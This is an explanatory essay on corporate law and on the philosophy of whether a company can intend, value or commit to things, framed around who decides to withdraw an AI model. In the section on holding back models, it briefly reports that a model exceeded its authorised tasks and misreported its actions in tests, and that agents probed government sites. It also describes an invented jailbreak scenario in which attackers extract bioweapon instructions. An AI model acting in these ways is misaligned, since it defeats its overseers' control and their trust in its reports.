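# Whether a company can hold commitments or values, and who inside it decides to shut down an AI product

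## The two questions and the words needed to ask them

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and people who write about them, now often make statements like "The company is committed to withdrawing the model if it proves dangerous." A model here is the trained software behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Its maker usually keeps the software and sells access to it over the internet, so it can cut off that access after release. A customer who has built a business on the model needs to know how far to trust such a statement, as does a regulator deciding whether to rely on it.

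The sentence raises two questions. One, prompted by the word "committed", is whether a company, as distinct from the people in it, can undertake, intend or value anything. A commitment in the full sense gives someone else grounds to complain if the company breaks it. "We care deeply about safety" gives no such grounds and is a stated value, which is something a company says it cares about, whether or not its decisions show it.

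The other question, about "withdrawing", is which person or body would take the decision, and by what right. Answering one question doesn't necessarily answer the other. A company might owe its customers a duty to withdraw a dangerous model but have no employee with a clear mandate to do it. Or a head of security might hold that mandate, and use it, at a company that had never made any promises.

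### How a company decides

A company acts only through people, and company law determines whose decisions count as the company's. Delaware is a useful example because many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated there. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do. The directors must be human beings, and they decide as a body. If a majority of them attend a meeting, a majority vote of those present is the act of the board, unless the company's own rules require more.

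Shareholders normally elect the directors, but they do not run the business. According to a text on Open Casebook, a library of free law textbooks, every American state has an equivalent of section 141. A shareholder who thinks a model is dangerous therefore cannot order anyone to switch it off. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove the directors, with or without a reason. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can normally remove them only for cause.

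The board in turn hires and fires the senior executives and sets long-term strategy, according to *The Delaware Way*, on the state's Delaware Corporate Law website. It leaves most other decisions to those executives. The statute has no fixed list of offices. Each company sets its officers' titles and duties in its bylaws (its internal rules) or in a board resolution. One has to read those documents to learn whether a chief executive may withdraw a model without asking the board.

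A board can also hand powers to a committee of its members, which in Delaware can be a single director. The committee can exercise nearly all the board's authority, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote, such as a merger. Neither exception covers pulling a model off the market, so a board could leave that decision to one director.

Officers in turn delegate some decisions to teams below them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company now monitors its most capable models during training and testing. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That is too little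 time for a director to convene a board. The procedure covers only research work, though, and a team that can stop an experiment does not necessarily have the power to shut down a product that millions of people use.

Directors seldom see the evidence themselves. The statute protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and outside experts, although according to the state's guide, they should read such reports critically. Under the business judgment rule, courts leave even an unwise decision alone if directors with no conflicting interest made it carefully and in good faith. A court would therefore rarely overturn a decision by an AI company's board to keep a lawful model on sale, or to remove one, if the board had taken care.

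These are default rules, which a company can change in its certificate of incorporation, or founding charter. The charter can give some of the board's powers to other people, or give one class of shareholders the right to pick particular directors. Two AI companies may therefore list the same job titles but distribute power quite differently.

### Developer, host and deployer

One firm may train a model, another may run it, and a third may deal with the customer. A developer trains the model. A host serves it, meaning its machines receive each request and compute the reply. A deployer uses the model in its own product or work, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. A single firm can do all three. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models, serves them from its own data centres and builds them into its search engine.

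The company that develops a model and the company that runs it can be separate, as on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers other firms' models to its customers. According to the AWS documentation page *Data protection*, a developer delivers its model to AWS, and the Bedrock team copies the software into accounts that the team owns and operates. The developer has no access to those accounts and cannot see customers' prompts or the model's answers. A developer that wanted to remove its model from Bedrock would have to go through AWS.

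Documents use these words differently, which makes them harder to compare. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems once they are in use, separates the developer from the firm that serves the model, which it calls the deployer. Under the European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a deployer is instead anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A "provider" is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The Act's sense of "deployer" is more convenient because it leaves "host" for the firm with the machines.

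### What "shutting down" can mean

A developer can restrict an AI product in several ways without shutting it down, though people speak as if the product were simply on or off. The list of measures most useful to an outsider is in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. *Deployment corrections* draws on incident response in cybersecurity to set out what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. It sorts the measures into restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on uses, and full shutdown. Much of the detail comes from earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues.

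The table arranges the main measures roughly from mildest to strongest. Two of them have no separate entry in the 2023 classification.

| Measure | What changes | Category in O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking users | Particular people or groups lose access | User-based restriction |
| Limiting use | The developer caps prompts, users or applications, or forbids high-stakes uses | Access frequency limit or use case restriction |
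| Removing a feature | The model stays available without, for example, customer fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) | Capability or feature restriction |
| Returning to an earlier version | Users get an older model in place of the faulty one | No separate entry |
| Suspending access | The model goes off the market, perhaps temporarily | Shutdown: full market removal |
| Retiring the model | The developer ends an older model's availability as planned, usually because of cost or a replacement | No separate entry |
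| Deleting the weights | The developer destroys the numbers that training produced and without which the model cannot run | Shutdown: decommissioning |

The order is only rough, because a developer can combine measures and apply them narrowly. Instead of blocking particular users, the developer can use an allowlist, which names the users who keep access and cuts off everyone else. An emergency service could then keep using a model that the public had lost. The 2023 report mentions rollback, or returning to an earlier version, only in passing and warns that the earlier version may have the same fault.

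Withdrawal here means ending or suspending access to a deployed model because of a risk, a fault or an order. In two early cases, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta removed Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. They expect companies to hesitate more once a shutdown would break their customers' applications, and in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths.

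A larger case came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The order formally restricted one group of users, but its effect was a full suspension.

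All of this depends on the developer still controlling access. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and O'Brien and colleagues regard their measures as largely unenforceable for such models. Deletion has a similar limit, because the copy on a host's machines remains after the developer destroys its own.

Ansari examined the public documentation of AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for procedures to slow access, suspend a customer, phase out a version and, in a catastrophe, terminate the platform. He rated such procedures as partly in place at all four companies, but his examples are routine. Anthropic's Safeguards Team can slow, suspend or end a customer's access, and OpenAI gives advance notice before it retires a model. He cites no company's procedure for terminating its platform in a catastrophe. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists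 standard playbooks for decisions such as when to revoke access or roll back a version among the work still to do.

Even a document written to prepare companies for an emergency can fail to identify who makes the decision. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate their scheme with invented incidents. In one, criminals and political operatives misuse a model after its developer raises the hourly limit on prompts. The security team's manager alerts the chief information security officer and calls an emergency meeting, and the team chooses to restore the limit. In another, attackers get past a model's filters and extract instructions for making a biological weapon. After a similar escalation and meeting, "Company C decides" to remove all access. O'Brien and colleagues don't specify who at the meeting had the power to do that, though they recommend that every developer put the whole process under one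 clear owner.

### Holding back a model and pausing training

A company can also stop a product before any customer has it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model had gone beyond the tasks it was authorised to do and had not always disclosed its actions accurately. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* called this a rare instance of a major developer "pulling" a new release. The verb is misleading, since the model had never been available to the public. The decision did not apply to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month.

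A few days earlier, OpenAI had paused the training of its most powerful models. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) counts this as the company's second such halt in three months. The two decisions are easy to confuse, but the Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) covers both and reports that the incident behind the pause involved a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. A training pause delays future models and leaves current products on sale. It is some evidence that a company will give something up for safety, but weak evidence of what the company would do with a dangerous product that was already earning money.

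Some models are only partly released. On 30 September Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, a restricted release but kept it from the public "for now", according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-6 Astra to paying customers but kept its strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. In most such cases, the company has withdrawn something only if someone who had access lost it.

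In the EU's AI Act, "withdrawal" means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Taking a system that deployers already have out of service is a "recall". A developer that withdraws a model from its customers in the everyday sense has therefore recalled it under the Act.

### The order of checks

A reader can examine the opening sentence, or any claim like it, in six steps. Following them in order saves work, because a sentence that attributes only a vague concern for safety to a company gives the reader little reason to look for a duty behind it.

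1. What is the speaker attributing to the company? Attribution means treating an act, belief or intention as the company's own, by a philosophical argument or a legal rule. "Is committed to withdrawing" attributes an undertaking, while "knew the model was dangerous" attributes a belief, and the evidence for one is no evidence for the other.

2. To whom exactly? "The company" might be a parent firm, a subsidiary, a nonprofit that controls them, or a chief executive talking to a journalist. Philosophers also dispute whether any company is a corporate agent, that is, something that itself believes, intends and acts, or whether such talk is shorthand for its members.

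3. What binds it? The undertaking may rest on a statute, the charter, a contract with customers, or a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on severe risks. It may rest on nothing except the company's reputation. The condition needs the same scrutiny: "if it proves dangerous" means little until somebody has fixed what counts as proof and who judges it.

4. Who may decide on paper? This is formal authority, the right to decide that law, charter, contract or written policy gives to a person or body.

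5. Who decides in practice? Real authority, or effective control over the decision, usually lies with whoever has the information or the technical access, and that may be someone else.

6. Who outside the developer can decide? A government can order a suspension, as Anthropic learned in June 2026. A host can stop serving the model from its machines. And the bank can take the chatbot off its own website on any afternoon it likes, whatever the developer thinks of the risk.

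## Whether a company can have intentions of its own

Everyday speech cannot settle whether a company is an agent. People say "General Motors is reopening a plant," but they also say "My car is burning fuel." Lampert (2016), in *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations*, uses similar sentences to show that grammar alone doesn't make something a person. People also tend to reason about companies as though they had minds, according to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). This tendency helps explain why such talk comes naturally, but it isn't evidence that the talk is true.

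The claim that some intentions belong to the company itself needs an argument. If they do, "the company intends to withdraw the model" could be true even while the chief executive privately hopes to keep selling it. Otherwise, the sentence is shorthand for the intentions of people, and a reader needs to know which people. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades. Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues report in *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law* that business ethicists have reached no consensus.

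### French's decision structure

Much of the debate goes back to the philosopher Peter French's paper *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). French distinguished two senses of responsibility. People who ask who is responsible for an event sometimes only want to know who did it. At other times they want someone to answer for it, and then they must show that the person caused the event and intended to. A company can be responsible in this second sense only if it can act intentionally. French also saw that talk of a company's intentions would prove little if it were just shorthand for the intentions of its directors.

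His solution was what he called the corporation's internal decision structure. A set of lecture slides on the paper, *Corporate Moral Agency*, describes its two parts. One is an organisation chart, which shows the posts in the company and their levels of power. The other is a set of recognition rules, which people inside the company use to tell whether something counts as the company's decision. These rules cover procedure, such as who must vote, and policy, because a decision has to fit what the company is generally trying to do.

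In a hypothetical AI company, the organizational chart gives a three-person risk committee the power to withdraw a model. The three meet, with proper notice, and raise their hands for withdrawal. This event can be described both as three people raising their hands and as the company deciding to withdraw the model. French holds that these descriptions are not equivalent. If the same three people had raised their hands over lunch, the first description would still have been true but the second would have been false, because under the recognition rules, a show of hands at lunch doesn't count as a company decision.

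One member may have voted out of fear of a lawsuit, another to embarrass a colleague who had championed the model, and the third because a replacement was nearly ready. None of these is the company's reason. But if the company has an established policy of removing any model that gives real help to people building weapons, and the vote is consistent with carrying out that policy, then on French's account we can properly say that the company acted for reasons of its own. A corporate desire to avoid giving such help and a corporate belief that this model gives it caused the withdrawal. An act with that explanation is intentional, so the company intended to withdraw the model.

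French compared the structure to chess, with the chart as the set of pieces and the rules as the ways each piece may move. A game consists of many moves by different pieces and is more than any one of them. He also distinguished a company's public image from its general policy, which he called its "basic belief", a phrase he took from a businessman. A page about safety on an AI company's website is part of its public image, and is evidence of its policy only to the extent that people in the company use it to make decisions.

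French concluded from this that companies are full moral persons, with the rights and duties of that status. Several later defenders claim less. Lampert mentions Rita Manning and Kendy Hess, who hold that a company can be a moral agent without being a moral person. The claim that a company can intend something is weaker still, and could be true even if French were wrong about rights.

Critics complained early on that real companies do not decide things the way their charts suggest. A committee may meet only to approve what two executives settled by telephone. Defenders can answer that the decision structure need not be the official one. Pettit, following Hess, allows that it may work through a widely distributed network of smaller structures. This answers the objection but makes the theory harder for an outsider to apply, because an outsider can read an official chart but usually can't see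 the network.

The words "consistent with" raise a further difficulty. A vote can match a policy by accident. Company policies are also often worded so loosely that withdrawing a model and keeping it would both be consistent with them, and the account would then give the company a reason for whatever its committee did. French's defenders could tighten the condition by requiring that the policy actually guided the vote, so that under a different policy the committee would have voted differently. That test seems better but harder to apply, because minutes don't record how a committee would have voted under a different policy.

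Even the tightened version leaves open the possibility that "the company intends" is shorthand for a longer account of the people who wrote and followed the policy.

### A committee that contradicts itself

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit address this worry at length in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Their argument rests on a puzzle about voting that legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit showed that the puzzle is general and called it the discursive dilemma.

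In the risk committee example, members A, B and C agree that the company should withdraw the model if, and only if, the model adds serious risk and the safeguards cannot be repaired in time. They then vote on each condition and on withdrawal.

| | The model adds serious risk | The safeguards cannot be repaired in time | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
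| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Every member has applied the rule correctly. Yet by majority vote the committee holds that the model adds serious risk, that nobody can repair the safeguards in time, and that the model should stay on sale. Together, these three views contradict the rule every member accepts. This happens because different pairs of members form the majorities on risk and repair. A and B think the risk is serious, A and C think repair is impossible, and only A believes both.

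The outcome now depends on which questions the committee votes on. If it votes only on withdrawal, which List and Pettit call the conclusion-driven approach, the model stays in service. If it votes on the two conditions and applies the rule to the results, which they call the premise-driven approach, the model is withdrawn, even though the members' views are the same in both cases. A chair who knew those views in advance could get either result by choosing the questions.

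The committee might live with the contradiction for a while if nobody asked it anything. But the engineers need to know whether to cut off access, and a regulator may want to know whether the company considers the model dangerous. If the committee decides each answer by majority vote, it will tell the regulator that the model is dangerous and can't be fixed in time, and tell the engineers to leave it running.

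So it has to settle on a consistent set of views. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight patterns of answers, and the rule permits four of them:

- serious risk, no timely repair, withdraw;
- serious risk, timely repair, keep;
- no serious risk, no timely repair, keep;
- no serious risk, timely repair, keep.

The committee's majority verdicts match none of these. It must reverse one verdict to reach any of the first three, and two to reach the last. Whichever it picks, it will hold a view on at least one question that two of its three members reject, so it cannot simply adopt the majority view on every question.

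A company can be committed to a decision that every member would reject if asked directly, as a case from List and Pettit shows. Three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of those conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet each condition passes by two votes to one. If they have agreed to let the conditions decide, their company is now committed to the sacrifice. A sceptic can't say here that one member won, as they could in the committee example, where each of the first three patterns belongs to somebody and a committee that withdraws the model has the same views as A.

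It is hard to call this decision shorthand for what the workers think of the pay sacrifice, since they unanimously think the opposite.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules fails in the same way as majority voting. Their theorem covers any procedure that takes each member's complete set of yes-or-no judgments and produces one set for the group. They require the group's set, like each member's, to be complete, consistent and deductively closed. A complete set contains either each proposition on the agenda or its negation, and a consistent set never contains both. A deductively closed set also contains whatever on the agenda follows from the propositions already accepted.

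They then place three conditions on the procedure:

- *Universal domain*: it must work for every possible combination of views, as long as each member's own views are rational in the sense just given.
- *Anonymity*: it must give the same result if members swap their sets of judgments, so no member counts for more than another.
- *Systematicity*: it must treat all propositions alike. The group's verdict on each depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way every time.

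According to the theorem, no procedure meets all three conditions and always yields a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgments. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people whose agenda includes at least two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. On the committee's agenda, "withdraw" serves as the claim that both are true, because the members have made it depend on the two conditions.

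The votes in the table show why it holds for three people. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that two propositions with equally many supporters must get the same verdict. Three propositions here have two supporters each: "the model adds serious risk", "the safeguards cannot be repaired in time" and "do not withdraw". If the group accepts all three, it must also accept "withdraw", which follows from the first two and contradicts the third. If it rejects all three, it must accept "withdraw" to be complete, but withdrawal implies both serious risk and no timely repair, which it has rejected. The procedure therefore fails whatever threshold it uses.

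The same pattern of votes can occur in any larger committee with an odd number of members. A committee with an even number can fail more simply, by splitting evenly over withdrawal. "Withdraw" and "do not withdraw" then have equal support, so the committee must accept both or neither.

The theorem covers only yes-or-no judgments. A committee could instead pool probabilities, for instance by averaging them. If each "yes" on a condition stood for 90 per cent confidence and each "no" for 10 per cent, the committee's average would be about 63 per cent on each of the two conditions. This would avoid the contradiction for the moment, but the committee would still need a rule setting the probability at which the company withdraws a model. The average would also be a level of confidence that no member has.

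List and Pettit explain that real groups manage to be consistent by giving something up. A group can drop anonymity and let one person decide. They think many corporate bodies do something like this, giving the directors implicit authority to keep the body's views coherent, subject to revolt by the shareholders. A group can also drop systematicity and give some questions priority, as the premise-driven approach does. It is then hard to agree which questions are the premises. A safety researcher may want to start from the risk and work towards a decision, while a sales director may start from the conviction that the company cannot withdraw its best-selling product and infer that the risk must be tolerable.

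A group can also drop completeness and accept only propositions that a supermajority supports. List showed that a threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency, where k is the number of propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one. The committee has three propositions, so it would need more than two thirds, which means all three members would have to agree. They are not unanimous for or against any proposition in the table, so the committee would have no view on any of them, and the model would presumably stay on sale by default.

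The remaining practical option is to limit disagreement, perhaps through discussion before the vote. Majority voting is safe if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all the "yes" votes are on one side and all the "no" votes on the other, because the group then ends up with the views of the person in the middle. A, B and C cannot form such a line. Each of the three questions leaves a different member outvoted by the other two, so all three would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

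Only some of these escape routes give a company views of its own. If a founder settles every question, the company's judgments are the founder's. If members agree closely enough to be ordered along a line by their views, the company's judgments are those of the middle member. The company can arrive at a view that no member holds only if it ranks its questions or uses a similar procedure. The argument for corporate intentions is therefore much stronger for a company that works through committees and written criteria than for one that a single person dominates. A job title or a certificate of incorporation doesn't show which kind a company is.

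The problem is more common than the table suggests, because groups often decide related questions at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces in January, after a majority vote, that it will cut taxes, and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. The members may never have voted on all three questions at once, but the earlier decisions bear on the new one, and the party must either respect or revise them. A company that has published criteria for withdrawing models is in a similar position. When its staff find a dangerous fault, the committee members' current preferences may conflict with those criteria.

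### From a consistent view to an agent

A procedure can give consistent answers without being an agent, as a pocket calculator does. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit explains what else an agent needs, using an example from *Group Agency*. A robot six inches high is on a table strewn with bottles. When a bottle falls over, the robot turns its eyes towards it, rolls across and stands it up. It leaves upright bottles alone. It makes mistakes only in odd conditions, such as when the lights are off or somebody has put down a photograph of a fallen bottle.

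Pettit thinks it natural to call this robot an agent because it represents its surroundings, has a purpose, and reliably acts to achieve that purpose in the light of its representations. He argues that companies fit the same description. They have goals, form judgments about markets and opportunities, and in normal conditions act on those judgments to pursue their goals. Companies do this through the psychology of their members rather than through electronics, but Pettit holds that only the pattern matters to whether something is an agent.

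The risk committee's company could fail this test. Suppose its stated purpose is to keep dangerous models off the market. When testers report a dangerous fault, the company should come to treat the model as dangerous and then cut off access to it. If such reports arrive regularly and nothing follows, either the company isn't judging the models to be dangerous or it doesn't have the purpose it states. One missed report might be the equivalent of the lights being off, but ten would be hard to explain that way.

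Some theorists of the firm reject the idea that a company can have intentions by comparing companies to markets. Commentators say that "the market" thinks bank shares are overpriced, but nobody believes that the market literally thinks. On this view, a company is likewise just a web of contracts between investors, managers and workers. Pettit answers that the conclusion doesn't follow. Trees and animals both consist of cells, and the fact that trees are not agents doesn't show that animals are not. A company, unlike a market, has a central structure for making decisions, which gives a basis for predicting how the company would respond to new evidence.

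Unlike the robot, companies can also state their own purposes. Pettit argues that when an authorised officer announces what the company will do, the announcement helps settle what the company intends under its rules, rather than reporting the results of a staff survey. The other members are then expected to act accordingly. If the announcement is a promise, it raises further questions about the company's values and commitments. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) also lists an authorised spokesperson or "constructed voice" among the things a group agent needs, along with the flexibility to act as its goals require and the acquiescence of its members.

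### The case that only people intend and act

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez has attacked these views for decades. In 2003 he defended two claims against them. One is that individual members are always causally responsible for anything a company does. For example, a company can withdraw a model only if somebody votes, somebody passes on the instruction, and somebody changes the settings that give customers access.

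Pettit can accept all of that. He already says that a company works through its members' psychology, and the bottle robot does nothing without its motors. But the comparison is not quite fair, because a motor has no intentions, whereas the engineer who receives the committee's instruction does and may refuse. That gives an individualist some reason to look for the intention in the engineer and the committee members, who everyone agrees have intentions, before attributing another to the company.

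Velasquez also claims that a company has only "as if" intentions and never really intends anything. Saying that a company intends something may describe its behaviour, which looks as though an intention lay behind it. Or it may prescribe how people should treat the company, as when the parties to a contract agree to treat a signature as settling what the firm means to do.

Whether a company has real intentions or only acts as if it does depends on what an intention is. For Pettit, an intention is any state that fits with a system's representations and purposes and leads to suitable action. If he is right, a company with such states has real intentions. Other philosophers think that mental states also require experience. A company plausibly has no experiences apart from those of the people in it, so on this view it would at best imitate an agent. This disagreement is about minds in general,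 so facts about companies seem unlikely to resolve it.

In *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency*, Rönnegard (2015) gives another individualist argument. He holds that a moral agent must be able to intend, to act and to do so autonomously. In the chapter *Corporate Autonomy*, he concludes that the founding theories, which place these abilities in the corporate structure, fail to show that a company can intend or act. He calls autonomy the most crucial condition. A company could be a principal that directs its members only if it had intentions independent of them. Otherwise the members would be directing themselves, and any responsibility would be theirs.

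The workers who vote themselves a pay sacrifice are the obvious counterexample. No member favours the decision, yet it directs them all. If they later sign the order for the safety guard, they do so because of what their company decided. Pettit had already argued in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), the main target of Rönnegard's chapter on autonomy, that groups which hold themselves to consistency in this way are subjects with intentions.

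An individualist has a good answer, which is that the workers chose the procedure and each of them intends to accept its results, including unwelcome ones. Any of them could refuse, or propose to change the rules, at any time. They act on their own intention to abide by the outcome and their belief about what the outcome was. On this view, List and Pettit's procedure works like a tie-breaking coin toss. If two people agree to toss a coin to choose a restaurant and end up at one that neither much likes, nobody says that the coin or the pair had a mind of its own.

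Unlike a coin, a company can keep track of its past decisions and give reasons for them. If it ranks its questions and respects its earlier judgments, its decisions will be consistent over the years, and an outsider who knows those judgments can often predict the next one. Still, the individualist has shown that the voting argument proves only that a company's view on a given question need not match its members' views on that question. The company's view may depend on other things its members think, and List and Pettit don't need to deny this. Rönnegard does require independence from the members, and he and List and Pettit mainly disagree about whether independence on individual questions is enough.

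Lampert objects to a different part of the theory. He regards the premise-driven procedure as a sort of computer built into the group's constitution, which takes premises from members and produces their logical consequences. He argues that this kind of rationality is easy to achieve, since a chess program has it too. He is willing to grant that companies are intentional agents and denies only that this makes them moral agents, because they lack self-awareness, among other things. His objection counts against French's move from intention to moral personhood, but not against the claim that a company can intend to withdraw a model.

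The same division appears among followers of Immanuel Kant, who based morality on the reasoning of individual agents. Mansell and colleagues introduce two of them. Amy MacArthur argues that members can deliberate from the group's standpoint, which differs from their own, and so arrive at a principle of action that belongs to the group. Tobey Scharding thinks that a company's acts should be broken down into what each person contributed. She uses the scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo, whose staff opened fake accounts, to recommend studying how workplace values shape individual decisions. MacArthur's account partly answers Rönnegard, because a member who asks "what should we do, given our policy?" may reach a conclusion that isn't their own preference.

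### Intentions that earn their place by predicting

Some philosophers judge whether something has intentions by its behaviour, without looking for a hidden inner state. Daniel Dennett argued that to have beliefs and intentions is to be something whose behaviour others can usefully predict by assuming that it has them. He called making this assumption the intentional stance. For example, a person playing against a chess computer does best to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and can ignore the circuits. Pettit cites Deborah Tollefsen, among others, for extending the idea to organisations, and he agrees that companies are best interpreted as having purposes and acting on them.

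A defender of this approach can readily answer Velasquez's point about causes. Lampert quotes Dennett as allowing that there may always be another way to explain what a thing does, such as a purely physical one. The intentional stance only has to work. Outsiders usually have no alternative to it anyway. A customer of an AI company cannot interview several hundred employees about their motives, but can observe what the company has done and use that to predict what it will do next.

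The chief objection is that the standard is too low. Dennett himself remarked that one can trick an apple tree into "thinking it's spring" by lighting a small fire under it in late autumn, which makes it blossom. If companies have beliefs in the same sense as apple trees, we learn little by saying that they have them. Pettit flatly denies that trees are agents. An interpretivist can reply that the stance adds more for a company than for a tree. Attributing beliefs to the tree adds almost nothing to the statement that warmth makes it blossom. But a company reacts sensibly to test results, lawsuits, new rivals and changes in the law, and a few assumptions about its goals replace a very long list of separate triggers.

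A more practical problem is that several intentions may predict the same behaviour. Microsoft's quick withdrawal of Tay fits an intention to protect the public from the chatbot's output as well as it fits an intention to protect Microsoft's reputation. Telling the two apart requires a case in which they would lead to different actions, such as a dangerous fault that the public hasn't heard about in a product that earns a great deal. Such cases are rare, and outsiders are the least likely to learn of them. One or two withdrawals that cost the company little are therefore weak evidence of a particular intention.

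How long a pattern of behaviour lasts can also help show whether the intention behind it belongs to the company or to someone inside it. Morrison and Mota, two scholars at Oxford's business school, describe a "corporate mind" as a set of long-lived beliefs about how the world is and intentions about how it will be, which together drive what the organisation does. If a company stops withdrawing faulty models the day its head of safety resigns, that person's intentions were a better basis for predicting withdrawals than the company's. If the habit survives two or three changes of leadership, explaining it only in terms of individuals becomes awkward.

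How useful an interpretation is depends on its purpose, so the right one may vary with who is asking. A CEME review of *The Moral Responsibility of Firms*, the collection that includes Pettit's chapter, reports one contributor's view that people can properly treat a group as an agent in several ways, depending on the setting. An investor forecasting next year's products may find it useful to treat a whole corporate group as one agent, while an employee trying to get a fault fixed needs to treat each department as a separate agent. Courts have their own reasons and rules for treating companies in particular ways.

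### What "the company intends" can mean

Suppose a spokesperson for the invented company says on Tuesday, "The company intends to withdraw the model by Friday." The committee voted on Monday as shown in the table, and the company's rules base the decision on the two conditions. The official decision is therefore to withdraw the model, although B and C would both rather not. B runs the engineering team that would have to cut off access.

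Someone who agrees with French, or with List and Pettit, can call the spokesperson's sentence true because the right body reached the decision by the right procedure and the decision fits the company's policy. B and C's personal doubts don't make the sentence false. But the spokesperson needs reason to think the company will act on the decision, because on Pettit's test an agent must act on its judgments with some reliability. The relevant evidence would be the committee's terms of reference, the record of the vote and the instruction to the engineers.

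On Velasquez's or Rönnegard's view, the sentence is acceptable only as a summary, and here it's a poor one because it hides that two of the three people who made the decision dislike it. A careful individualist would say that the committee's rules required withdrawal, that A supports it, and that B has orders to carry it out by Friday and has not said whether the team will comply. This is longer, but a customer who depends on the model would learn more from it.

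An interpretivist would look at what the company did after earlier votes. If it has carried out unwelcome votes before, "intends to withdraw" is the best available forecast, and the sentence is justified. If B's team has twice let such votes lapse while the model kept earning money, the better interpretation is that the company intends to keep selling it, even if the minutes record a vote to withdraw it.

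The readings differ more when the company has not yet made a decision and the speaker says only that it "would withdraw" a dangerous model. French's defenders can point to a policy, if the company has adopted one through its own procedures. An interpretivist can offer a forecast, which is only as reliable as the company's record. For an individualist, the statement can refer only to what the current directors and officers plan to do, and a speaker who means that should name them, since their successors may have other plans.

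## Whether a company can hold values and keep commitments

A company can change its intentions without breaking a commitment. Suppose its risk committee votes on Monday to withdraw an AI model by Friday, then sees what this would do to revenue and votes on Wednesday to keep it on sale. That may be greedy, but if the company had told nobody about the plan, it has broken no promise. Now suppose that on Tuesday an authorised officer had promised the withdrawal to a hospital that was worried about the advice its patients were getting from the model. If the model is still on sale on Saturday, the hospital has grounds to complain, and the company's change of mind doesn't excuse it.

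Valuing something is different from intending or promising something. A company that values safety gives it weight in many decisions, including ones nobody foresaw when the company wrote its policies. It can do this without promising anything. A company can also keep a promise about safety only because it fears a lawsuit. Evidence that a company keeps its word is therefore poor evidence of what it cares about, and vice versa.

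### Undertakings that nobody can cancel alone

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert studies how people bind one another. In *Joint Commitment* (2015), she begins with one person's decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso but absent-mindedly walks the other way. When she notices, she rightly scolds herself, because her decision still stood. But she can drop the plan whenever she likes, and then it no longer binds her.

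A joint commitment binds two or more people as one, and normally they can cancel it only together. To create one, each person must openly express readiness to be bound in this way with the others, and all must know that everyone has done so. An exchange like "Shall we dance?" and "Yes, let's" is enough. People can jointly commit to pursuing a goal, holding a belief or valuing something "as a body". Roughly, this means they must together act and talk as a single holder of that goal, belief or value would, though none of them has to hold it privately.

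*A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) illustrates the consequences of a shared commitment with two people, Marta and José, who are walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta has the standing to demand that he carry on and to rebuke him for stopping. A passer-by does not obviously have that standing. If José wants to go home, he needs Marta's agreement. This is so even if both secretly hope never to arrive and each plans a way to stop. In Gilbert's view, Marta has this standing because she helped make the commitment, and so helped settle what they both ought to do.

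How binding a commitment is depends heavily on who the parties are. If the three members of the risk committee resolve together to withdraw any dangerous model, they are committed to one another. If B quietly tells the engineers to wait, A and C can rebuke B. A customer can't do so on the same basis, because the customer was never a party, and the three can agree to drop the resolution whenever they like. An agreement between the company and the customer is harder to escape, because the company cannot release itself.

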